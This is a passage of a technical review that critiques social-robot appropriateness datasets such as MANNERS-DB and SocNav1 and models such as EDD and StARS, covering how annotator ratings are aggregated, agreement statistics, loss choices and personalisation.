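A lower error for one action doesn't necessarily mean the network learned that action better. The simple network had an error of 0.390 for carrying drinks within a circle and 0.547 for vacuuming along an arrow. The ratings for drinks hardly depended on the scene, so a network that always gave the same answer would have done quite well. Ratings for vacuuming depended much more on how close people were and which way they faced, so they were harder to predict.

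Both networks did worse when they had to learn the actions one at a time, as a robot that acquires new skills would. Over 16 steps, the simple network's error rose to 0.968, largely because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new actions overwrites what the network learned about old ones. The Bayesian network makes smaller changes to the weights with the least uncertainty, and its error rose only to 0.630. Some of the increase occurred because each action had only an eighth of the usual number of training samples in this test.

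All of these figures come from 100 test scenes with the same living room and the same kind of annotators as the training scenes. They measure how well a network reproduces those annotators' ratings of simulated rooms. Even if the network scored perfectly, the robot's behavior could offend most of the households that bought it.

### A conversation at 40 centimetres

Most of the ratings were consistent with studies of personal space. The robot's chores generally scored higher when it did them farther from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. Chores also scored highest when neither the robot nor the nearest person faced the other, whereas starting a conversation scored highest when they faced each other.

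But its score was highest in Hall's intimate zone, within about 46 cm of the nearest person, and fell steadily with distance. This surprised Tjomsland and colleagues, who had expected the score to start low in the intimate zone, peak in the personal zone and then decline. They report that in earlier experiments, people who had just met a robot wanted it in the social zone and let it into the personal zone only after some interaction.

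One possible explanation is that the annotators were looking at a still image from outside the scene. They saw a small robot next to a small person, and nothing was moving towards them. An annotator at a desk doesn't feel the urge to step back that someone might feel with a robot's face 40 cm from their own.

The rating task may matter just as much. The robot's position was fixed in each scene, and annotators rated what it might do next. A robot that stands right in front of someone and says nothing is arguably creepier than one that says hello, while a robot 5 metres away would have to call across the room. An annotator could therefore give conversation a 5 even in a scene where the robot was far too close. Experiments in which people choose a robot's distance instead measure how close they want it to be.

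Annotators also rated all eight actions on the same page. In a scene where the robot was inside a group, one annotator called starting a conversation "the number one action to do here" and ruled out cleaning and carrying. Talking with the robot looks more appealing when compared with having it carry a table through the group's conversation.

The still image probably explains part of the result, but the data aren't enough to separate its effect from the other causes. A better test would have the same people rate the picture and then experience the scene in person. *Detecting Perceived Appropriateness of a Robot's Social Positioning Behavior from Non-Verbal Cues* describes a dataset that could supply the in-person half. A robot repeatedly approached 30 people to deliver a spoken message, while the researchers varied the distance and background noise and tracked how people moved. Until someone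 makes the comparison, it would be unwise to use the MANNERS-DB scores to decide how close a robot should come before it speaks.

### Twelve people in Spain

SocNav1, an earlier dataset on where a robot may be in a room without disturbing anyone, had far fewer raters but describes them in much more detail. Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) report that 12 people supplied its 9,280 ratings over two weeks in April 2019. All were middle-class residents of Spain aged 22 to 45, and about 30 per cent were women. Three were researchers on the project and the rest were computer science students. Three of the 12 raters supplied 5,522 of the ratings, or about 60 per cent.

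This group isn't representative of people in general, or even of people in Spain, but a hospital in Osaka could read the description and conclude that it needs ratings from its own patients. MANNERS-DB has more raters per scene, but the hospital would know much less about them.

The raters saw plans of a room, with the robot in red, people in blue and objects in green. Parallel lines joined people who were interacting. The raters moved a slider between 0 (unacceptable) and 100 (perfect) to show how much the robot disturbed the people in general. Manso and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings record how people think they would feel in the room, which may not be how they would actually feel.

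They told the raters to feel free to express their own reactions, but also gave them guidelines:

- A robot disturbs people more the closer it is to them.
- A collision with a person should score 0.
- Entering the space that people need for an interaction should score at most 20.
- The score should fall as the robot interrupts more people.
- Closer distances are more acceptable in small, crowded rooms.

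A model trained on these ratings should learn to stay out of conversations, as Kendon's account suggests. But the researchers put that rule in the instructions, so the ratings are poor evidence that the 12 raters would have applied it on their own. The instructions probably also helped the raters agree.

Another kind of norm disappeared when Manso and colleagues prepared the data. They doubled the training set from 8,168 scenes to 16,336 by mirroring each one and giving the mirror image the same score. This is reasonable for distances, which are the same on both sides, but it teaches a model that left and right are interchangeable. A model trained this way can't learn that people in a building keep right. (SocNav1 has no movement in it, so there was little of this convention to learn anyway.)

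SocNav2, its successor, adds the speed and path of the robot and the people. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports that raters judged two statements about each scene: that the robot disturbed nobody, and that it was moving efficiently towards its goal without disturbing anybody. Comparing the two scores could in principle reveal when a robot is polite but slow. Six people produced 13,406 rated samples, and the researchers generated variations of these to reach 53,600, so the larger dataset still reflects only those six people's opinions.

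### More robots, fewer raters

MannersDB+ extended the 2022 dataset to different robot bodies. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the extended dataset has 1,000 living-room scenes for each of three robots: Pepper, the knee-high Nao, and PR2, a large two-armed robot on wheels. Annotators rated nine actions in each scene. When a network uses numerical features, three more inputs identify the robot, so the network can learn when people accept an action from a Nao but not from a PR2.

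The number of raters per scene fell from about 15 to about three. Doğan and colleagues report 9,238 annotators, but this looks like the number of completed rating sheets, since 3,000 scenes with an average of 3.08 annotators each would produce about that many. Some people may have filled in many sheets.

The annotators' written reasons also show that scores can reflect things other than manners. One of the researchers sorted a sample of these reasons and found recurring themes that included how busy people were, how crowded the room was, whether the action was safe, and whether the robot was capable of it. A low score for a Nao carrying a table might mean that the action is rude, dangerous or impossible for such a small robot, and a network trained on the score alone can't distinguish between these cases.

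Later models also used the image itself instead of a list of features. Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, trained theirs on MANNERS-DB pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. Robots in different homes share the part of the network that extracts features from a picture, but each keeps its own layers for turning those features into scores, so one household's preferences stay in that household. In the tests, though, each simulated robot learned from a portion of the same dataset, so there were no real households with different preferences.

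When a model learns from images, researchers don't choose its features, so anything visible can affect the score. But a picture doesn't show who owns the home. Researchers also still influence which visible details matter through how they train the model. In some training runs, Churamani and colleagues randomly flipped pictures left to right, which discourages a network from distinguishing left from right, much as mirroring does in SocNav1.

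### The same crowd in a different room

All the scenes in MANNERS-DB and the later MannersDB+ show a living room. Starting a conversation may be welcome in a crowded living room but disruptive in an equally crowded meeting room. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model this difference using OfficeDB, a companion dataset with 600 scenes in each of five office spaces: two big offices, a small office, a meeting room and a hallway. They used only the scenes with Pepper, 1,000 from the home and 1,000 from the offices.

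The EDD model uses software to find the people, animals and robots in each picture, then makes two copies. One shows only these figures on a blank background. The other shows only the room, with plain rectangles covering the figures. Ten decoy rectangles, placed where figures appeared in other scenes, make it harder to guess where anyone was standing. One network extracts features from the figures and another from the room, and a final set of layers combines both into nine scores. This lets the model learn that a tight circle of people means something different beside a sofa than beside a whiteboard.

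The model learns the rooms one after another, starting with the home. To limit forgetting, it keeps 60 old examples, about 5 per cent of the training set, and mixes them in with the new ones.

Karpinski and colleagues compared EDD with a version of Churamani's model, two general methods for learning across changing settings (DUCA and DARE++), and three small vision-language models. The vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, received each picture with a prompt and were not trained on the ratings. Besides the RMSE, the comparison uses two measures of how well predictions follow people's scores. The correlation is 1 if predictions and scores rise and fall perfectly together. The concordance also falls if the predictions are too high, too low or too close to the middle. If people give three actions 1, 3 and 5 and a model predicts 2.8, 3 and 3.2, the correlation is 1 but the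 concordance is only 0.20.

| Model | RMSE | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDD | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.375 |
| DUCA | 1.273 | 0.269 | 0.069 |
| DARE++ | 1.420 | 0.389 | 0.131 |
| Churamani's model, adapted | 2.091 | −0.054 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) | 0.844 | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-VL (1.3 billion) | 0.863 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion) | 0.864 | −0.158 | −0.014 |

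EDD comes first on every measure, but some of the models it was compared with were very weak. On a scale from 1 to 5, a robot that always answers 3 can never be wrong by more than 2 points, yet the adapted version of Churamani's model had an error of 2.091. That error probably reflects how badly the model transferred to the new task more than any strength of EDD.

The vision-language models' results show why RMSE alone isn't enough to judge a model. LLaVA's scores tended to go up when people's went down, yet its error was only 0.08 higher than EDD's. A model can get a respectable RMSE by staying near the middle of the scale, but a robot that used such a model would treat vacuuming through a meeting much like vacuuming an empty hallway. Karpinski and colleagues take the weak correlations as support for the view that general-purpose models don't capture appropriateness well enough by themselves.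 But these three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what the newer models could do.

Splitting the picture, the paper's central idea, made only a small difference. A version trained the same way on the whole picture had an error of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.78 and 0.55 for EDD. These differences are within the variation between test runs. When both versions could learn all six rooms at once, the whole-picture version had a slightly lower error, 0.75 compared with 0.76. The stored examples helped a little more. Without them, EDD's error rose from 0.78 to 0.81.

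EDD is also slow. It took about 7.5 seconds per picture on the researchers' modest hardware, nearly all of it spent finding the figures. Somebody walking at an ordinary pace covers about 9 metres in that time, so in a hallway the scene would often have changed before the robot finished judging it.

### Averages of three and averages of fifteen

EDD's error of 0.783 is higher than the 0.463 reported in 2022, but the simple 2022 network had an even higher error, 1.21, when Doğan and colleagues retrained it on MannersDB+. Much of the difference between the 2022 error and the later ones may come from what the researchers compared the predictions with. The 2022 error appears to be measured against the average of about 15 ratings per scene. Karpinski and colleagues averaged about three, and Doğan and colleagues seem to have used individual ratings.

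An average of a few ratings partly reflects who happened to rate that scene. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of s, the average of n of them typically differs from the whole crowd's average by s ÷ √n. A model that misses the whole crowd's average by m will then have a measured error of about

√(m² + s² ÷ n)

With m = 0.35 and s = 1.15, values picked to fit the published results, the same model would get three very different errors:

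| Compared with | Measured error |
|---|---|
| One person's rating | 1.20 |
| The average of 3 ratings | 0.75 |
| The average of 15 ratings | 0.46 |

These are close to the published errors of 1.21, 0.783 and 0.463, so nobody can rank the three models by those figures. The datasets and rooms also differ, so the similarity doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

One person's view of what is appropriate also counts for more when there are fewer ratings to average. If a single annotator in MANNERS-DB changes a rating from 5 to 1, the scene's average falls by 0.27. In EDD's training data, the same change lowers the average by 1.33, which is enough to turn "appropriate" into "inappropriate".

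## What does a single appropriateness score hide?

Collecting more ratings makes an average appropriateness score more stable, but the average can still hide disagreement. If ten people rate a robot's vacuuming and the average is 3 out of 5, all ten may have found it tolerable, or five may have given it a 1 and five a 5. A robot that receives only the average will act the same way in both cases, even though half the people in the second case want it to stop.

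Aggregation combines many people's ratings into one value. Some researchers go further and remove the disagreement. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) tests whether models can judge a robot's unprompted actions in videos. The researchers first dropped applicants whose agreement with the others on 20 trial samples was below the group's average, which left eight students. Four annotators then judged each action, and the researchers dropped the actions on which they didn't agree strongly enough. The remaining labels were consistent, but anyone with unusual standards had little chance of influencing the labels.

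MANNERS-DB kept its individual ratings, so its published figures give some idea of how far people differed.

### How far the annotators agreed

The usual measure of agreement for such ratings is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance a researcher cares about divided by the total variance. In its simplest form, annotator j's rating of scene i has three parts:

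xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all scenes, rᵢ is how much better or worse people in general find scene i, and vᵢⱼ is how far this annotator departs from people in general. The intraclass correlation is then

ρ = σᵣ² ÷ (σᵣ² + σᵥ²)

where σᵣ² is the variance between scenes and σᵥ² is the variance between ratings of the same scene. It is 1 if everybody gives a scene the same rating and the scenes differ. It is close to 0 if knowing the scene hardly helps to predict a rating.

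Tjomsland and colleagues report two values for each action, one for a single annotator's rating and one for the average of several. These are the values for the scenes in which the robot worked within a circle:

| Action | One annotator | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping | 0.339 | 0.860 |
| Vacuuming | 0.317 | 0.848 |
| Carrying big objects | 0.256 | 0.805 |
| Picking things up | 0.192 | 0.740 |
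| Carrying small objects | 0.087 | 0.533 |
| Carrying warm food | 0.068 | 0.465 |
| Carrying drinks | 0.048 | 0.378 |
| Carrying cold food | 0.043 | 0.355 |

The scene accounts for just under a third of the variance in ratings of vacuuming, but only about a twentieth for drinks. The rest comes from differences between annotators and from carelessness, and this calculation can't separate the two.

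The averaged values are much higher because individual differences partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the value for an average of k annotators:

ρₖ = k·ρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Tjomsland and colleagues give k, the number of annotators, as 15. For vacuuming, 15 annotators should give a value of 0.874, but the published value is 0.848, which matches 12 annotators. All 16 pairs of published values, for both circles and arrows, also fit 12. Doğan and colleagues report an average of 14.73 annotators per scene. The calculation normally uses the same number for every scene, so the researchers may have kept 12 ratings per scene without reporting it.

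The slip does little harm, but the formula shows why an averaged value is poor evidence of agreement. The value for drinks would rise from 0.378 to 0.75 with 60 annotators, even if they agreed with each other no more than before. It would fall to 0.13 with three annotators, as in the later MannersDB+, if they differed as much as those in the first dataset.

Whether 0.75 is high is partly a matter of taste. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest that values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.9 good and above that excellent. All 16 of the single-annotator values are poor by this standard. Of the averaged ones, six are good, four moderate and six poor. (Koo and Li wrote for clinicians, and they want the bands applied to the range of uncertainty around each value, which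 Tjomsland and colleagues don't give.)

Koo and Li point out that a low intraclass correlation can reflect disagreement between raters or a lack of variation among the things they rate. The correlations therefore don't show that people disagree more about drinks than about vacuuming. Suppose the variance between scenes is 0.025 and the variance within them is 0.5. The correlation is 0.048, and a typical rating is about 0.7 points from its scene's average. If the variances are 0.1 and 2, the correlation is still 0.048, but a typical rating is about 1.4 points away.

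We can roughly estimate the true figure for drinks from the network's errors. The simple network had an error of 0.390, apparently measured against averages of 12 to 15 ratings. If it predicted people's average opinion perfectly, all of that error came from chance variation in the averages, which with 12 ratings means individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. If it learned nothing about the scenes and always gave the same score, the standard deviation would be about 1.1, and the scenes themselves would differ by only about a quarter of a point. On these assumptions, both explanations are true. People in general hardly care where the robot carries drinks, but individuals still differ by more than a point about whether it should.

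### High agreement and Cronbach's alpha

Tjomsland and colleagues nevertheless write that their dataset had high annotator agreement, and they give this as their reason for testing the network on altered labels. The single-annotator values don't support the claim of high agreement. At best, the annotators agreed somewhat about which rooms are bad for noisy or bulky chores.

The researchers also report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, at 0.885 for the circle actions and 0.851 for the arrow actions. Both are comfortably above 0.70, a common threshold for a good result. But alpha usually measures something else. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that internal consistency, which alpha is meant to capture, concerns how the items in a test relate to one another. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of questionnaires, treats agreement between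 raters as a separate kind of reliability. In its standardised form,

α = K·r̄ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)·r̄)

where K is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between two of them.

Tjomsland and colleagues don't specify the items, but they report one alpha for each set of eight actions, so the items are presumably the actions. If so, alpha is high when people who rate one action highly also rate the others highly. Suppose Ana gives every action a 5 in every scene and Ben gives every action a 1. They disagree as much as the scale allows, but alpha is 1, its maximum.

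Something milder probably happened in MANNERS-DB. If the eight items were the actions, an alpha of 0.885 requires an average correlation of about 0.49 between them. Some of this correlation arises because a good room for mopping is also a good room for vacuuming, but the single-annotator values limit the rooms' contribution to about 0.14 on average. The remaining 0.35 must come from some annotators rating everything higher than others did, so the high alpha would mostly be evidence that annotators differed.

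### Two distances and their average

When people differ, a trained model still has to produce a number, and the loss that its engineers choose determines which one. Suppose 70 per cent of the people in a building want a robot to stop 0.8 metres away and 30 per cent want it to stop at 1.3 metres. Most of the models discussed so far learn by reducing squared error, and the value with the lowest average squared error is the mean:

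0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.95 metres

Nobody preferred 0.95 metres, which is 15 cm too far for the majority and 35 cm too close for the minority. An engineer who uses absolute error instead gets the median, 0.8 metres, which is exactly what the majority prefers but half a metre too close for everyone else.

Both losses treat a robot that is too close as no worse than one that is equally far off in the other direction. If crowding is worse, the engineer can give it a higher cost. Let a be the cost of each metre too close, b the cost of each metre too far, and F(d) the share of people who would be happy with distance d or less. Now move the robot back by a tiny amount ε. The people who want more room, a share of 1 − F(d), each gain a·ε. The others each lose b·ε. Moving back is worthwhile as long as

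a·(1 − F(d)) > b·F(d), that is, as long as F(d) < a ÷ (a + b)

The robot should therefore stop at the distance where F(d) reaches a ÷ (a + b), which is called a quantile. If a and b are equal, the fraction is one half and the distance is the median again.

If crowding is three times as bad, the fraction is 0.75. Only 70 per cent of people are satisfied with 0.8 metres or less, so the robot should stop at 1.3. If crowding is only twice as bad, the fraction is 0.67 and 0.8 metres is enough. The table gives the average cost per person, with b set at 1:

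| Robot stops at | Costs equal | Crowding twice as bad | Crowding three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 m | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1.30 m | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The mean is not the best choice in any column. The best distance switches from 0.8 to 1.3 metres when crowding becomes 2⅓ times as bad, so a small change in the engineer's opinion about crowding can move the robot by half a metre.

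The rule can also be used to work out what a given setting assumes. In the Zagreb hotel lobby, the cautious setting of 146 cm was far enough for nine guests in ten, so it is the best choice if a centimetre of crowding is nine times as bad as a centimetre of extra distance. The Argentine setting of 80 cm was far enough for only 16 per cent, so it is best only if crowding is less than a fifth as bad per centimetre as extra distance, a ratio few hotel managers would defend.

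Choosing the ratio also means weighing some people against others. In the building with two preferences, the robot never needs to stop closer than 0.8 metres or farther than 1.3, so only the minority is crowded and only the majority finds the robot too distant. This means that a and b each apply to a different group. An engineer who keeps the software's default squared error is also making this choice, probably without noticing.

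The quantile rule assumes that each extra centimetre is as bad as the last. This may be wrong for personal space, if people mind a robot crossing some boundary but don't much care how far past it goes. The engineer would then do better to count how many people the robot offends.

### Left, right and the middle

The average of two conventions can be worse than either, whereas an average distance is at least a compromise. Suppose people in some buildings keep right, walking half a metre right of the corridor's centre line, and people in other buildings keep left by the same amount. If a model is trained on equal amounts of data from both to minimise squared error, the robot will drive down the middle, where it's in the way of oncoming people in every building. If 60 per cent of the data comes from keep-right buildings, the robot will drive 10 cm right of centre, which is hardly better.

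Minimising absolute error puts the robot on the majority's side instead of in the middle. The robot then follows the convention in 60 per cent of the buildings and meets people head-on in the rest. Changing a and b doesn't help, because any fixed ratio still gives a single answer for all the buildings, and the model has no input that tells them apart. More ratings won't solve this unless the data include the building or something that reveals its convention.

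Mirroring scenes, as Manso and colleagues did with SocNav1, can cause the same problem. A mirrored dataset of moving robots would contain a keep-left example for every keep-right one. A model trained on it to predict positions by minimising squared error would favour the middle, even if every original example came from a keep-right country.

### Predicting one person's rating

If people differ in consistent ways, a model can try to predict each person's rating instead of the average, which is called personalisation. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from recommender systems, the software that suggests films based on what similar viewers liked. It treats annotators as the viewers and scenes as the films.

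The method only works if the same people rate many scenes, as they did in MannersDB+. Ozbey and colleagues count 444 annotators. Doğan and colleagues reported 9,238, but that is the number of annotations, each of which is one person's set of ratings for one scene. The average annotator therefore supplied about 21. A table with a row for each annotator and a column for each of the 3,000 scenes would still be more than 99 per cent empty, so StARS has to fill in the missing ratings.

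Training minimises the total error over all the individual ratings:

L = Σ δ(y, ŷ)

where y is the rating that annotator u gave action a in scene i, ŷ is the model's prediction of it, and δ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. A network that receives only the scene can also train on individual ratings, but it has to give the same prediction for everyone. StARS also receives the annotator's identity. Its starting point is

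ŷ = (pᵤ ⊙ qᵢ)ᵀ rₐ + bᵤ + bᵢ + b

Here pᵤ, qᵢ and rₐ are lists of learned numbers that describe the annotator, the scene and the action. The model multiplies the first two lists entry by entry (⊙), multiplies each result by the matching entry for the action, and adds up the products. The three offsets record how generous the annotator is in general (bᵤ), how favourably people rate the scene (bᵢ) and the overall level of the ratings (b).

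So far the model knows a scene only by its identity, so it would have nothing to go on in a new room. A separate network φ therefore turns the scene's features xᵢ, such as people's distances from the robot, into another list:

hᵢ = φ(xᵢ)

The model adds this list to what it has learned about the particular scene:

q̄ᵢ = qᵢ + hᵢ

The final prediction uses hᵢ a second time, outside the part that depends on the annotator:

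ŷ = (pᵤ ⊙ q̄ᵢ + hᵢ)ᵀ rₐ + bᵤ + bᵢ + b

The extra hᵢ gives the model a prediction for people in general, which it can rely on when it knows little about the annotator. To give φ a useful start, Ozbey and colleagues first train it with a temporary output layer g, which predicts the ratings of all actions from the scene alone:

ŷ = g(φ(xᵢ))

They then discard g and train everything else together. They also rescale each action's ratings so that 0 is that action's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

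A simplified example has only one number in each list. Suppose a scene has q̄ = −1 and h = −0.2 because a robot vacuum would be noisy there, and r for vacuuming is 1. Ana and Ben are both fairly generous, with an offset of 0.3, and the other offsets are 0. Ana minds noise, so her p is 0.8. Ben barely notices it, and his is 0.1. The model predicts

Ana: 0.8 × (−1) − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.7

Ben: 0.1 × (−1) − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0

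If vacuuming has an average rating of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, this becomes 2.2 for Ana and 3 for Ben. (In practice the lists are longer, and nobody tells the model that any of its numbers stands for noise.)

Ozbey and colleagues added StARS to five kinds of network on MannersDB+ and six on SocNav1, and it improved all eleven. These are the results for the best one on each dataset:

| | Scene only | With StARS |
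|---|---|---|
| MannersDB+, error (RMSE) | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| MannersDB+, correlation | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| MannersDB+, concordance | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| SocNav1, mean squared error (ratings from 0 to 1) | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| SocNav1, correlation | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| SocNav1, concordance | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Squaring the correlation shows that the model accounts for about 32 per cent of the variance on MannersDB+, up from about 10 per cent. SocNav1 left less room for improvement, probably because its guidelines had already led the 12 annotators to agree more.

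### Taste, habit and familiar faces

The improvement shows that knowing the annotator or the scene helps predict the scores, but StARS may not have learned what each annotator considers good manners. Some or all of the improvement could come from its offset for each annotator, bᵤ, which can capture a general habit of giving high or low marks. Ozbey and colleagues don't report how well a model with offsets alone would do.

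Such habits are common in crowdsourced ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) distinguishes leniency, a rater's tendency to mark everything high or low, from the halo error, a failure to tell different criteria apart. Workers in the study avoided extreme ratings more when they judged several criteria at once. The MANNERS-DB annotators saw all eight actions on one page, so both errors could have affected their ratings.

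If the reading of Cronbach's alpha above is right, about a third of the variance in MANNERS-DB comes from some people rating everything higher or lower than others. StARS accounts for an extra 23 per cent or so of the variance in the extended dataset. Rating habits could in principle explain that entire gain. They probably don't, because the two datasets differ and part of that third may be a passing impression of one scene, which a fixed offset for each rater can't capture. Only a test with offsets alone would show how much of the gain comes from rating habits.

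A person's habit of scoring high or low matters less to a robot than which actions they prefer. If Ana scores every action one point lower than Ben, they still rank the actions the same way, so a robot choosing between mopping and serving drinks should do the same for both. The difference matters when the robot decides whether to act at all. Suppose it takes only actions that score above 3. If Ana's scores are low because she finds robots intrusive, it should do less around her. If she just never gives high scores, it will stand idle when she would have welcomed its help. Her ratings are identical in both cases, so somebody would have to ask her why they are low.

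Statistical models for tests that people mark can at least separate different kinds of strictness. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) uses one term for how strict a rater is on a given item and another for how strict the same rater is towards a given candidate. If actions were the items and scenes were the candidates, the first term would capture Ben's dislike of robot vacuums everywhere and the second his objection to one room.

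Some apparent tastes are also just noise. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analysed how people rate photographs, jokes and smells. In one set of photographs, the average opinion of each picture accounted for 26 per cent of the variance, while individual differences and noise together accounted for 49 per cent. For jokes, the figures were 8 and 60 per cent. People smelled 20 of the substances more than once, which made it possible to test whether their differences from the average were stable. The correlation between a person's first and later deviations was only 0.31. If ratings of robots are similar, much of what looks like personal taste would change if people rated the same robots again.

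Ozbey and colleagues split their data in a way that makes the results look better than a newly delivered robot could achieve. They held back a random fifth of the annotations for testing, so nearly all the annotators in the test also appear in the training data. The model trained on an average of about 17 annotated scenes, or 150 individual ratings, from each annotator, and few buyers would rate that many scenes before using their robot.

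The training and test data also share scenes. If three people rated a scene and one of their annotations is in the test data, at least one of the other two is in the training data 96 per cent of the time. StARS has an offset and a list of numbers for each scene, so it can use other people's ratings of the same picture. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with personalisation. Doğan and colleagues used a stricter split in their own experiments, keeping all the ratings of an image on the same side.

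Ozbey and colleagues argue that StARS can personalise from a small number of early interactions, because its accuracy rose fastest with the first additions of training data. This is encouraging, but those data were a random sample of everyone's ratings. A more convincing test would leave some annotators out of training, give the model five of their annotations and see how well it predicts the rest in rooms it has never seen.

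### Asking for reasons

Another way to find out why Ana and Ben differ is to ask them. Doğan and colleagues used a language model to sort the annotators' written reasons in MannersDB+ into seven categories, then trained a network to correct GPT-4o's predicted ratings using those categories. Its error was 1.09, compared with 1.21 or 1.22 for similar networks that weren't given the reasons. StARS, which uses the annotator's identity instead, also had an error of 1.09.

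The two figures come from different tests, so neither method is clearly better. An advantage of using reasons is that it works for someone the robot has just met. But each annotator gave reasons for the same scene whose ratings the network had to predict, and someone who writes that the robot is too close to a child has more or less revealed the rating. A robot would also have to ask for reasons again in every new situation, which would interrupt people.

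### Predicting the range of opinion

A robot that can't identify the people around it could still predict how opinions are spread. The 2022 network did some of this by estimating a variance along with each score. But a mean and a variance can describe very different crowds. Suppose ten people rate vacuuming in each of two rooms:

| Rating | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 people | 1 person |
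| 2 | none | 4 people |
| 3 | 6 people | none |
| 4 | none | 4 people |
| 5 | 2 people | 1 person |

In room A, two people object to a robot vacuuming and most are neutral. In room B, half object and the other half approve. The appropriateness ratings in both rooms have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.6, so a network that predicts only the mean and variance can't distinguish the two rooms.

An engineer could instead have the network predict the probability of each of the five ratings. Training would reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the rating a person chose. The robot could then follow a rule such as "vacuum only if fewer than a quarter of people would object", which would allow vacuuming in room A but not in room B. The quantile rule is a simpler option. With the right weights, a network learns to predict the score that four-fifths of people would match or exceed,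 so a few enthusiasts can't outweigh a large minority who mind.

Checking such predictions takes many ratings of each scene. If 20 per cent of people object, the share who object in a sample of 15 annotators will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and in a sample of three by about 23. MannersDB+ is therefore a poor test of whether a network correctly predicts the spread of ratings for any one scene.

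Disagreement also seems hard to predict. Doğan and colleagues split scenes into two groups by how much their ratings varied, then asked people to guess, for 100 scenes from each dataset, whether others would agree. Random guessing would score 0.50. The nine people who judged MANNERS-DB scored 0.50, and the eleven who judged MannersDB+ scored 0.45. The best classifiers scored 0.64 and 0.56, respectively. The lower score on MannersDB+ may partly reflect labels based on only about three ratings, which often agree or differ by chance.

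Even a perfect forecast of the spread of ratings for each chore would not show whether the same people are in the minority each time. Suppose 30 per cent of people object to each of a robot's ten daily chores. If their objections are unrelated, each person objects to three chores a day on average. If the same people object each time, 30 per cent object to everything the robot does and the rest object to nothing. The predictions for each chore are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data that link each person's ratings across chores, such as the data StARS uses.

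### One score per group

A designer could predict one score per group, such as wheelchair users or night-shift nurses, instead of a single score for everyone or a separate score for each person. This works well if the groups differ in what they prefer. For example, if the 30 per cent who want the robot at 1.3 metres are all wheelchair users, two settings satisfy everyone.

Using a separate average for each group works badly if the groups' preferences overlap. Suppose 80 per cent of the people on one floor and 60 per cent on another want a robot to stay 0.8 metres away, and the rest want 1.3 metres. The averages are 0.9 metres for the first floor and 1 metre for the second. A robot that follows them keeps a slightly different distance on each floor, but nobody gets the distance they want. The country averages discussed earlier have the same problem, since they seem to account for only about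 a fifth of the variation in preferred distances.

Combining several traits may do better than a single label. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people a 78-item questionnaire about traits such as age, personality, empathy and trust in robots, and kept the ten whose answers differed most. For each of 1,800 scenes, each of the ten chose one or more preferred actions from five reasonable robot actions. The study then tested how well vision-language models predicted these choices with and without the person's profile.

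Every model did better with profiles. A small version of Qwen3.5 gained the most, going from 54.6 to 71.4 per cent. But for each combination of person and model, the researchers report the result for the best way of presenting the profile. If they chose it after seeing the results, some of the gain is luck, because the models had only one attempt without a profile.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because a model could raise its score by naming more actions without learning anything about the person. Half of the score measures how closely the model's set of actions matches the person's, and the other half is the share of scenes in which the model names at least one action the person chose. People chose 2.24 actions on average, but a program that named all five every time would get full marks on the second half and between 54 and 62 per cent on the first. Its overall score would be 77 to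 81 per cent, before a small adjustment for how consistently each person answered, while the best models with profiles score about 74 or 75. A more informative test would be to give each model the wrong participant's profile and see whether its predictions got worse.

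## Whose conduct does a robot copy when it learns from recorded movement?

Ratings show what people say about a robot's actions, often while sitting at a desk and looking at a picture. Engineers can instead train a robot on recordings of how people actually move, called demonstrations. The robot then copies whoever walked past the camera or held the controller, in the places and at the times the researchers chose.

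### Copying a walker and copying a driver

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Software cuts each recording into moments, and each moment has an observation o (what the sensors picked up) and an action a (how fast the demonstrator moved and turned). A network π learns to predict the action from the observation by reducing the total error

Σ ‖a − π(o)‖²

This sum doesn't measure politeness, so a demonstrator who cuts through a conversation counts as a correct example, just like one who goes around it. Squared error also averages paths that pass on the left with paths that pass on the right, as it does with ratings, and could send the robot straight at an oncoming person. Newer networks can avoid this by choosing one of several plausible paths, but the robot then follows each habit some of the time.

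Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, copies the demonstrators' apparent priorities instead of their individual actions. As Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) explain in *From Learning to Relearning*, it starts from the observed paths and works out what rewards would account for them. The robot then looks for actions that make the long-term total

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the demonstrators took detours around groups, the inferred rewards should include a penalty for going through one, and the robot can apply it in a room that no demonstrator ever entered. But if they also took wider detours around some people than others, the rewards may include that too.

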